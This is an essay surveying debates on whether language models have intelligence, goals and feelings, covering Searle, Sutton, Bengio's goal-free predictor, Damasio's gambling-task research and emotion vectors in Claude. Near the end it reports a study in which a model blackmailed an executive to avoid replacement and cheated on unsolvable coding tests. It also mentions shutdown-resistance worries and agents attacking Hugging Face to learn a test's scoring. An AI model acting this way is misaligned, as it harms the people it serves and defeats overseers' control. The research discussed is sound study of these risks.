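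*Representation in large language models* treats the rulebook as a lookup table, but Searle meant the argument to cover any program. The rules could include steps for learning, reasoning or calculating the next token from billions of weights, and the man would still not understand Chinese. A language model's ability to generalise therefore answers Block's argument but not Searle's.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a single neuron doesn't understand English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, Searle argued, and still not understand Chinese. But if he could somehow do that, he would be carrying out a process that could discuss Chinese poetry but that he couldn't explain in English. His ignorance doesn't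 obviously settle whether that process involves understanding.

Ali Hasan, in the Daily Nous comments, points out that Chen and colleagues don't address Searle's Chinese room argument. They hold that a system has a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen in other circumstances. The room could answer such questions in Chinese, so by their standard it has a world model. Searle would say that nothing in the room knows what the answers are about. Anyone who defends their view has to explain why Searle is wrong.

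The argument is less of a problem for most classic definitions of intelligence. Searle grants that the room gives excellent answers, and Legg and Hutter care about understanding only where it affects performance. Even if Searle is right, a system could plan, solve problems and acquire skills without understanding in his sense.

### Does knowing how a machine was built explain its behaviour away?

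In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that they compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. But people designed and built language models, which work by statistically optimised prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, Vannacci argues, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

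Engineers know the training objective and every arithmetical operation in the network, but they can't tell from these what method the operations carry out. Researchers had to examine the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out how it adds 36 and 59.

Vannacci's standard is also impossible for any computer to meet, because even the behaviour of a computer that reasoned perfectly would follow from its mechanism. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, most people would say they had explained human intelligence rather than shown that humans lack it. Vannacci could answer that humans are intelligent by definition, because the concept was made for them. But then the difference between people and machines would come from how we use the word, not from what we know about their mechanisms.

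### Judging the systems of late 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's Greg Brockman had already said he personally thought so. AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's published results with a long list of past proposals.

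Many of the proposals need a robot or a long period of observation. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wanted machines to qualify for the jobs people do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Astra had excellent results in mathematics, programming and the ARC-AGI-3 games, but nobody had directly tested it on some of the other abilities on the list. AGI Society could cite results on Turing's game only from earlier GPT models.

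A claim about AGI should also specify which model weights and surrounding software it refers to. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. Astra formalised and checked the proof. As AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. A contributor to Leiter Reports goes further and doubts that "an LLM" is a single thing that could be intelligent at all, since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. This seems too strong, because a fixed set of weights with fixed software around it is definite enough to test.

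Models look less capable in tests of ordinary professional work than in their best benchmark results. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. None of the models reached the level Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to recognise which findings mattered. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

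Most adults would also fail Epoch's test, because it sets the standard of a specialist research group. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models lack general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it, which requires no more than individual people have. The result also undermines the idea that a high benchmark score shows a system can do a professional's job, since two models with nearly the same benchmark scores differed by 17 points on Epoch's test.

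*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, instead tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question. Nearly three-quarters of the errors came from misinterpreting images.

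A drop of this size doesn't need a special explanation. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt will get five in a row right only $0.97^5$ of the time, or about 86%. Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions to be hard for AI, building them from ones that some model had got wrong. Even so, the exam tests consistency, which we take for granted when we judge people by their behaviour. If a colleague can read a clock today, we expect her to be able to read it tomorrow, even if someone moves it to another wall.

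### What a survey of experts can show

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this figure as a judgement on language models.

The survey is good evidence that AI researchers did not broadly agree that bigger models would lead to AGI, whatever the heads of AI companies were saying, but it can't show that the 76% were right. The question was about a route to AGI, so someone who expected AGI within five years could still answer "very unlikely" because they thought it would take a new idea. The answers also depend on what each person meant by AGI. A researcher who required a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar house and one who required only expert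 conversation could agree about everything GPT-4 could do and still give opposite answers.

Researchers know better than most people which tasks are hard for current methods, so their doubts about planning or memory deserve weight. But whether a system that behaves intelligently *is* intelligent is partly a philosophical question, and experience training neural networks gives them no special authority on it. The survey also came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, so it records what researchers expected of systems they had not yet seen.

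## Whether intelligence requires desires or goals

GPT-4 passed exams and attempted puzzles because people asked it to, and it did nothing when nobody typed anything. Some researchers think such a system can't be intelligent, however good its answers are, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. Most definitions of intelligence mention goals but rarely specify whose goals these must be, or whether the system has to care about reaching them.

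### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this objection in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy defined it. Something without goals is "just a behaving system".
2. Predicting tokens isn't a goal, because it "doesn't change the world". The tokens arrive whatever the model predicts.
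3. Without a goal, no output is better than any other, so there is no right thing for a language model to say.
4. A system with no standard of right and wrong can't learn from what happens to it. What it absorbed from text doesn't even count as prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a first guess at a truth that the system can check later.

Patel answered that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton's position is stronger, because a goal in the ordinary sense is something that behaviour helps to bring about, and predictions made during training don't change the document being predicted. The trained network isn't trying to lower its loss either. The training process, now finished, lowered the loss by changing the network's weights.

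But the third step doesn't follow from the second. A weather forecaster can't affect the rain, yet we can judge her forecast by whether it rains. Sutton makes the same point when he says that someone modelling the world has a ground truth, because they predict something and then see what happens. In training, the ground truth is the token that actually came next. It is a fact about a document, and it doesn't show what the model's own actions would lead to. Despite this limitation, some outputs are better than others.

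Sutton also claims that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that nothing surprises them. Patel replied that a model will readily say, if asked, what it expects a user to type next, and that models often notice halfway through a maths problem that their approach is wrong and start again. Sutton accepted that a model could answer such a question, but said it would make no adjustment if the user then did something else. He is right about the weights, but the output does adjust, since every word the user types affects what the model computes for the rest of the conversation. Later systems also fit Sutton's description badly. GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in unfamiliar games, which it could hardly have done without predicting their effects, though its training went well beyond text prediction.

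### Prediction and reward

Patel returned to the argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, which proposes that learning to imitate text is itself reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token.

The comparison is only partly accurate. In the earlier example, a sentence ends in "tea" three times out of four and in "coffee" the rest of the time. A system that earned a reward of 1 for each correct guess would do best by always guessing "tea", which would be right 75% of the time. Guessing each word as often as it occurs would be right only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. The logarithmic loss, by contrast, is lowest on average when the system gives each word its true probability. A bigger difference is that a move in chess changes the position the player faces next, while a prediction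 in training does not change the text that comes next.

More importantly, Patel argues that imitation can prepare a model to learn from rewards. Developers have used reinforcement learning to bring models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They couldn't have done this starting with an untrained model, because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, and a model that has learned to imitate human writing can produce them.

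Sutton partly conceded in the interview that models can have goals in mathematics, where they are "in some way given that goal to find the proof". He thinks the physical world is different, because a system has to learn the consequences of actions by acting. He also said that the reward in reinforcement learning is arbitrary: for a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts. The people who build a chess program choose its reward, so Sutton can't consistently insist that a goal come from the system itself. His argument describes a base model fairly well, but it doesn't rule out goals in a language model that has also had reinforcement learning. He can still object that such a model stops learning when people start to use it, but that doesn't bear on whether it has goals.

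### Four things that people mean by having a goal

McCarthy wrote about the *ability* to achieve goals, but Sutton treats this as a requirement to *have* them. A locksmith on holiday can still open locks even though she isn't trying to open any.

Pursuing a given goal, having a goal of one's own, wanting something and acting unprompted are different things. A chess computer can pursue a given goal, since it works towards checkmate whenever someone starts a game. A bacterium swims towards food although nobody set it the task, so the goal is its own, at least in the sense that it keeps the goal from one situation to the next. Few people would say that the bacterium wants food as a hungry child does. Wanting is a state of mind that combines with beliefs to produce action. For example, a child who wants a biscuit opens the tin she believes has biscuits in it. Acting unprompted is different from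 wanting, because an alarm clock rings unprompted every morning, and a prisoner may want to escape for years and never try.

Most definitions require only the ability to pursue a given goal, and none of those discussed here requires the system to want anything. Among the classic definitions, in Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's the environment or the task supplies the goal, while the 1994 statement and Wang's wording barely mention goals. Under DeepMind's levels, Legg's test of ordinary tasks and Hendrycks's ten abilities, the examiner decides what the system should do. OpenAI's charter requires more, since a "highly autonomous" system must work without someone directing each step, but it can still do work that other people want done.

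### The oracle and the servant

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set their own goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. But Daily Nous quotes them as saying that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess the ancient Greeks consulted about the future, treating the oracle as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. Johnson adds that they don't think AI systems become more intelligent as they become more autonomous.

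The comparison is convincing when it comes to acting unprompted. A programmer could set a timer to send GPT-4 a prompt every hour asking what it would like to do next. GPT-4 would then start tasks without a user, but nobody would think the timer had made it more intelligent.

Some of Sutton's critics make a similar point about whose goals count. A capable servant can run a household entirely according to an employer's wishes, and planning a banquet takes the same intelligence whoever wanted it. The example shows that we can judge how well someone pursues a goal without asking where the goal came from. It doesn't show that a mind with no goals could be intelligent, because a human servant also has goals of her own, such as earning a living.

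In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that the oracle is beside the point. He finds it plausible that general intelligence includes applying knowledge from one field to another, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. If so, language models aren't generally intelligent, and replying that intelligence doesn't require autonomy denies the claim without arguing against it.

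Conner is right that the oracle example doesn't settle this, but "new goals" could mean either new subgoals or new final goals. A programmer who has to fix an unfamiliar fault may first decide to reproduce it, then to find out which change introduced it. These subgoals are responses to a new situation, and they serve a goal that someone else supplied. AI agents form such subgoals routinely, and in the ARC-AGI-3 games they also had to work out what would count as winning. Adopting a new final goal, as when someone takes up astronomy for its own sake, is much less clearly part of intelligence. A person who never did so might seem dull or unfree, but could still be very good at solving problems.

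The difficult cases lie in between. An employee asked for "something useful on our falling sales" has to decide what would be useful, and deciding well takes judgement. Epoch AI found that leading models struggled to recognise which research results mattered, which suggests that they are weaker at this than at reaching a well-defined target. Conner also thinks his condition would rule language models out in principle, but that needs further argument, since later systems might have an ability that present ones lack.

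### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio shares Sutton's view that a pure text predictor has no goals, but considers this an advantage. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They worry that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach the goal once it was off.

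They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, can be highly intelligent with practically no affordances. A system is goal-directed, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 3/4 because it occurs three times out of four has no preference between tea and coffee. If its developers counted the loss on "coffee" twice, the best probability for "coffee" would rise from 25% to

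$$\frac{2 \times 0.25}{0.75 + 2 \times 0.25} = 40\%,$$

and Bengio and colleagues would say that the model now had a preference. This stretches the word, since a biased forecast isn't an attempt to get anyone to drink coffee. But it makes clear what they want to keep out of training.

A language model can easily acquire goals. Training on human feedback can supply them, and so can ordinary software that writes a goal into the prompt. In the second case, the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written, and the software carries it out. Unlike a language model, the Scientist AI is meant to model the world itself and not just human writing.

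*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The system would record most of its sources as "someone claimed that X" rather than as "X", so that it could learn, for instance, that people fear death without imitating the fear. Its training would depend only on a fixed body of data and some starting assumptions, never on what happened after it gave an answer. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It lists requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, calls the separation of understanding from preference a "design principle", which is accurate because nobody has yet built a system of this kind that matches the best agents.

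Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give reasons to doubt that intelligence can be fully separated from desires or goals. Even a sponge larva, which has only the beginnings of a nervous system, swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef. They argue that intelligence evolved together with agency of this kind, because an animal that acts can compare the result with what it expected and learn from the difference. They also cite AlphaZero, which became a better chess player by learning from games against itself instead of from human games. In their view, "inquiry is a form of agency" because a scientist has to choose what to look into and what to try.

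This is good evidence about how intelligence arose and one effective way to improve it, but it doesn't show that a finished system needs goals, any more than a retired chess player needs to keep competing to remain strong. Bengio and colleagues partly answer the point about inquiry by proposing to put any agency that creative thinking needs into separate software that people can inspect. But then the predictor alone might not be able to do everything a scientist does, and if the predictor and the software together could, the combined system would have goals. LawZero is now studying such extensions (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

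*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that once people act on a predictor's answers, those answers become one of the causes of the events they describe. Suppose a trusted system must predict whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails; if it predicts survival, the bank survives. Either prediction would come true, and a system trained on the outcomes could learn to choose whichever was easier to fulfil. This is why Bengio's group insists on fixed data. Sutton's remark that predicting tokens influences nothing therefore holds for training on old documents, but not for a system in use.

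Companies may have little interest in goal-free systems even if they work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concedes that a question-answering oracle is possible in theory but predicts that economic pressure will favour systems that need less supervision.

### Does ChatGPT want anything?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act.

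According to interpretationism, a tradition in philosophy, a system really has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by supposing that it has them. For example, we explain why someone picks up an umbrella by supposing that she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a chatbot isn't ruled out because it only produces text, since a person who could act only by typing would still have desires, and some language models control robot arms anyway. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. After playing as the responder, GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as the proposer. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but after playing as the proposer it would accept a smaller share as the responder.

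They consider instability a more serious problem. A slight rewording of the prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to find a single aim behind its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers:

- **Each conversation is a separate agent.** The GPT-4 that plays chess with someone on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it wrote on Monday.
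- **One stable goal lies behind all the conversations.** This might be pleasing the user, with the model's statements varying because it doesn't always say what it believes.

The first answer sets a very low bar for having desires. A model that "wants" to win because a user proposed a game is pursuing a goal it was given, and calling this a desire explains little more. The second answer would give GPT-4 a goal of its own, but it is too easy to defend, because almost any helpful reply could count as an attempt to please. Refusals are a better test, because GPT-4 turned down some requests however much the user wanted an answer. If it had a single aim, that aim was probably closer to producing what OpenAI's raters would approve of than to pleasing the user.

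In the rival tradition, representationalism, a desire or goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether a network has such states, because researchers can examine everything inside it. So far, they find the evidence inconclusive on both views.

Agents that keep written plans may be stronger candidates for having desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on many theories of belief and desire, "language agents" have both, because they store their goals and beliefs as English sentences that guide what they do next. A theory that requires desires to work as they do in human brains could still exclude these agents. A chatbot's statements about its own wishes are much weaker evidence. As another commenter on Daily Nous remarks, a model that writes "Free me!" may only be producing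 the kind of text it learned from.

### What base models, chatbots and agents have

The table applies the four distinctions to a base model, to GPT-4 as a chatbot and to a typical agent of 2026.

| | Pursues a given goal | Has a goal of its own | Wants something | Acts unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Only by continuing a text whose writer has the goal | No sign of one | No good evidence | No |
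| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Yes, within a conversation | Perhaps a standing tendency to give answers that raters like | Unsettled | No |
| Agent of 2026 | Yes, over long tasks | Forms its own intermediate goals; final goals mostly come from people | Unsettled, with a somewhat stronger case | Usually needs a trigger, then continues alone |

The entry on an agent's own goals is the hardest to fill in. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a case from July 2026 that doesn't fit the old objection that software can't have goals because they belong to the person who runs it. Hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent, not a person, gave them that goal. But the goal may have served a task that people had set. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that their main motive seemed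 to be finding out how the test was scored.

How agents behave when circumstances change may therefore be better evidence of whether a goal is their own than where the goal came from. The attack would have been a means to an end if the agents had dropped it as soon as they learned how the scoring worked. If they had continued it after the test was over, with nothing left to gain, the case for calling the goal their own would be much stronger.

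## Whether intelligence requires feeling

A system could pursue goals, even goals of its own, and feel nothing when it reached them. Feeling here means felt experience, such as pleasure, fear or hunger, not behaviour that looks emotional. People who think a machine can't be intelligent without feeling may mean that the word "intelligent" doesn't apply to something that feels nothing, however well it performs. Or they may mean that people, and perhaps anything else that has to look after itself, can't act intelligently unless feelings guide them. Feelings could be necessary for intelligence in people without being part of what the word means. People need oxygen to do arithmetic, but a calculator doesn't, and oxygen isn't part of what "arithmetic" means.

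### Damasio's patients

The best-known evidence that people need feelings comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa. They studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, such patients keep average intelligence and memory but can't make proper decisions in daily life. They also lose much of their emotion. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) mentions experiments in which the patients showed no emotional reaction to what social scenes implied.

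Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on what he called somatic markers. Through experience, people come to associate an option with an emotional reaction, often a bodily one such as a tightening stomach. When they consider a similar option later, the reaction returns and steers them away from it or toward it. Someone who has lost these reactions can still list the advantages and drawbacks of an option but feels no aversion to a bad one.

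### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group designed a card game to test this. Each player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, though the players don't know that. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) list the first ten cards of each deck in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*:

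| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look generous but lose players an average of $25 per card, while C and D earn them an average of $25. In an experiment published in 1997, the researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when someone sweats slightly, a common sign of emotional arousal. Before healthy players could say which decks were good, they began to prefer those decks, and their skin conductance began to rise in the five seconds before a risky draw. On average, they had a hunch by about the 50th card and a clear idea by about the 80th.

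The patients' skin reacted after they won or lost, but not before a risky draw, and they kept choosing the bad decks. Several worked out which decks were bad and still chose them, which Bechara and colleagues consider the important result.

### What the players knew

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, the psychologists Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted that healthy players had been choosing well before they knew why. The 1997 experimenters had asked only open questions, such as what players knew about the game, and people often leave out things they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. It asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

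Each time, most of the students gave their highest rating to one of the two decks that were best in the cards they had seen so far. They identified a good deck more reliably than they chose one. Nearly all of those who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that unconscious signals may still have helped the students, but their choices can be explained without them.

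Maia and McClelland also questioned the skin measurements. In the original game, the bad decks have the most variable results. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks were more variable, players' skin conductance rose more before they drew from those decks. The rise may therefore reflect risk rather than a warning about a bad choice.

The patients might instead have had trouble giving up a choice that began very well. Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before the first loss. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of brain damage played about as well as healthy people. That is hard to explain if they had lost a general ability to sense bad options.

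Bechara and colleagues replied that abandoning a choice also requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is emotional. This reply preserves the hypothesis but makes it harder to test, unless someone can measure the stop signal separately. They added that some patients who can switch choices in simpler tests still fail the gambling task, which is a real problem for Maia and McClelland's argument.

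Healthy emotions aren't an especially good guide to this game either. Chiu and colleagues went back to Maia and McClelland's data and found that students who answered the original open questions drew 27 cards from the bad deck B, almost as many as the 28 they drew from the good deck D. Altogether they took 58.6 cards from good decks and 41.4 from bad ones. At the long-run rates, that earns

$$(58.6 - 41.4) \times \$25 = \$430,$$

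when drawing only from good decks would earn $2,500. The students seem to have liked decks that usually paid, even when a rare loss wiped out the gains. Bechara and colleagues themselves mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

Damasio and his colleagues think emotional signals can work without a person noticing them. Skin conductance measures sweat, and people can sweat without feeling afraid. Even if Damasio is right, the gambling task could therefore show that people need emotional processing to decide well without showing that they have to feel it. A related objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is that, on Damasio's account, the brain evaluates the stimulus before the body reacts, so it is unclear why the decision should have to wait for the body.

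### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, who had argued in 2023 that predicting text well requires understanding, described a similar patient in Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said the man had stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever was recalling something he had read and didn't name the patient. If it was one of Damasio's, "any emotion" may be too strong, since those patients did react when they lost money.

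Sutskever suggested that emotions influence people's value function in a way that evolution built in. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. Without one, a system that works through thousands of steps learns nothing until someone marks its answer. His example was chess: a player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Suppose that the player had a 60% chance of winning before the loss and has a 20% chance after it. With $V$ for the estimated chance,

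$$V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}} = 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4.$$

The player can treat that drop as a penalty straight away and avoid similar moves, even in a game they go on to win. Sutskever applied the same idea to mathematics, where a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn at once not to try it again.

Patel asked whether next-word prediction might already supply something like this. Sutskever thought it could, but said it wasn't obvious. Ordinary text does contain material a model could learn it from. Chess commentators write about who is winning, and programmers complain when a repair is going badly. To predict what they write next, a model has to judge how the game or the repair is going. But a model could describe a losing position without using that judgement to change course, just as the patients knew which decks were bad and kept choosing from them.

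Later in the interview, Sutskever said that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, "just more slowly". On that view, emotions make learning more efficient but aren't strictly necessary. A chess program can lose a million games and learn from the results. Learning speed matters more for animals, because a single mistake, such as falling off a cliff, can kill them.

Sutskever's patient is also weak evidence about machines. A man who has always made small choices by how he feels has no other method ready when he loses those feelings, but a machine could pick socks at random. Chess programs have scored unfinished positions for decades, and hardly anyone thinks they feel dread at a bad one. If emotions matter because they work as a value function, a machine can have a value function without feeling anything.

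The account of emotions in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), suggests that the comparison leaves a lot out. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and affects what a person remembers afterwards. Anger makes people more inclined to confront someone, and guilt makes them want to repair the damage. All three can mean that things are going badly, so a single number for how well things are going couldn't distinguish them. Sutskever did call emotions relatively simple, and thought this was why they still serve people well in a world very different from the one in which they evolved. He gave hunger as an exception, since it is a poor guide where food is plentiful.

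### Intelligence without consciousness

Descriptions of Damasio's patients also provide evidence about what the word "intelligence" means. Bechara and colleagues describe them as people whose "cognitive intelligence was largely intact" but whose emotions were impaired, and readers easily understand this. If feeling were part of the meaning of "intelligence", the description would be close to a contradiction. Someone could object that the tests missed what the patients had lost, and by McCarthy's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in the world, they had become less intelligent. But that is because they made worse decisions, and someone who felt nothing but still decided well would be no less intelligent by that definition.

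The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly separates intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which is about having experiences. The philosopher Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, defines intelligence as roughly the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour, and consciousness as subjective experience. Many researchers think that mice are conscious, although mice are far less intelligent than people. If they are right, consciousness doesn't require human-level intelligence. Whether human-level intelligence can exist without consciousness is harder to establish, because people are the only undisputed examples of human-level intelligence.

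Consciousness is also broader than emotional feeling. Chalmers lists sensory, emotional and intellectual experience as separate kinds, and thinks a mind without senses or a body could in principle have conscious thoughts about mathematics. A machine might therefore be conscious without ever feeling pleasure or fear.

Chalmers looked for evidence of consciousness in the language models of the time. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had believed the company's LaMDA model when it wrote that it was aware of its existence and sometimes felt sad. But when someone asked GPT-3 nearly the same question as LaMDA, with the word "not" added, it sometimes agreed that it was not sentient. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* discounts such reports in general, because language models learn to imitate human writing. Chalmers gave more weight to the models' broad abilities, because many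 theorists regard flexible use of information as a sign of consciousness. So intelligence could be evidence of consciousness even though the two are different properties.

Against this, he considered six things that consciousness might require and that these models seemed to lack:

- a biological make-up
- senses and a body
- models of the world and of oneself
- feedback loops in processing
- a "global workspace", where information from separate parts of the mind becomes available to all of them
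- a unified agent with stable goals

He thought it reasonable to give each at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. If the six chances were independent, the probability that a system lacking all of them was conscious would be at most

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 9\%.$$

Chalmers warned against taking the number seriously. The requirements aren't independent, which raises the figure, though he may have missed others that would lower it. He also cited the Othello experiments as some evidence of world models, so it is debatable whether the models lacked all six. He settled on a probability under 10% that the models were conscious. For more advanced systems with senses, memory and stable goals, he thought a chance of at least 25% within a decade was reasonable.

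If intelligence includes consciousness, we would have to use figures like these to decide whether GPT-4 was intelligent, and its reasoning and planning would matter only as indirect evidence. The classic definitions of intelligence avoid this because none of them requires feeling. People can use the word more strictly, but they would then need another word for the abilities Damasio's patients kept.

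### A body with something at stake

Damasio has also argued from biology that feeling matters for machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), he and Kingson Man argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overriding goal. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range they need to survive. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that feelings, on this view, are signals that something needs repair. A robot would need to sense its own internal state to detect threats to itself, and Man and Damasio hoped that soft materials and deep learning would make such robots possible.

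A stronger version of this view is that nothing can really understand words such as "hunger" or "danger" unless it can starve or get hurt. GPT-4 is a difficult case for this view because, in the test about the horrible curtains, it could explain that the friend would be hurt, though it had no home or friends. A defender can reply that GPT-4 had learned what people write about hurt feelings without grasping what hurt is. This is close to Searle's reply about the man in the Chinese room, and more correct answers wouldn't refute it. But the view looks doubtful as a claim about ability, since doctors treat diseases they have never had, and language models prove theorems whose truth makes no difference to their survival.

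An experiment could test whether having something at stake helps a machine learn. Researchers could build two robots with the same body, network and amount of practice, but let only one sense damage and low power and learn to avoid both. If that robot coped better with unfamiliar tasks that posed no danger to it, the result would support Man and Damasio's proposal. It wouldn't show that the robot felt anything, because a robot can return to its charger when its battery runs low without feeling hungry. A robot that learned to preserve itself would also have the goal that Bengio's group wants to keep out of AI.

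### Emotion concepts inside language models

Researchers have recently found representations of emotions in language models that affect what the models do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion, and recorded its activations. For desperation, for instance, they computed

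$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \bar a_{\text{desperate}} - \bar a,$$

where $\bar a_{\text{desperate}}$ is the average activation over the stories about desperation and $\bar a$ is the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result is a list of numbers, called an emotion vector, that the researchers could look for in other conversations or add to the model's activations.

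The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dangerous dose of 8,000 milligrams than for a dose of 1,000.

To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers gave the model a fictional role as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that had no honest solution, strengthening "desperate" also made the model much more likely to cheat, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its writing.

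These results are relevant to Sutskever's doubt about pre-training. The base model had similar emotion representations, so most of them seem to come from next-word prediction, although later training made gloomy and brooding ones more active. In one programming task, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once a cheat passed the tests, much as an estimate of how badly the task was going would. But a value function in Sutskever's sense also helps a system learn from its mistakes, and the study doesn't show that these vectors do that.

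Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any experience. Two of their findings support that caution. First, the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. If an active "desperate" vector meant that the model felt desperate, it would feel desperate whenever it read about someone facing eviction. A novelist's idea of a character's despair likewise shapes the character's dialogue, even if the novelist is enjoying the work. Second, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

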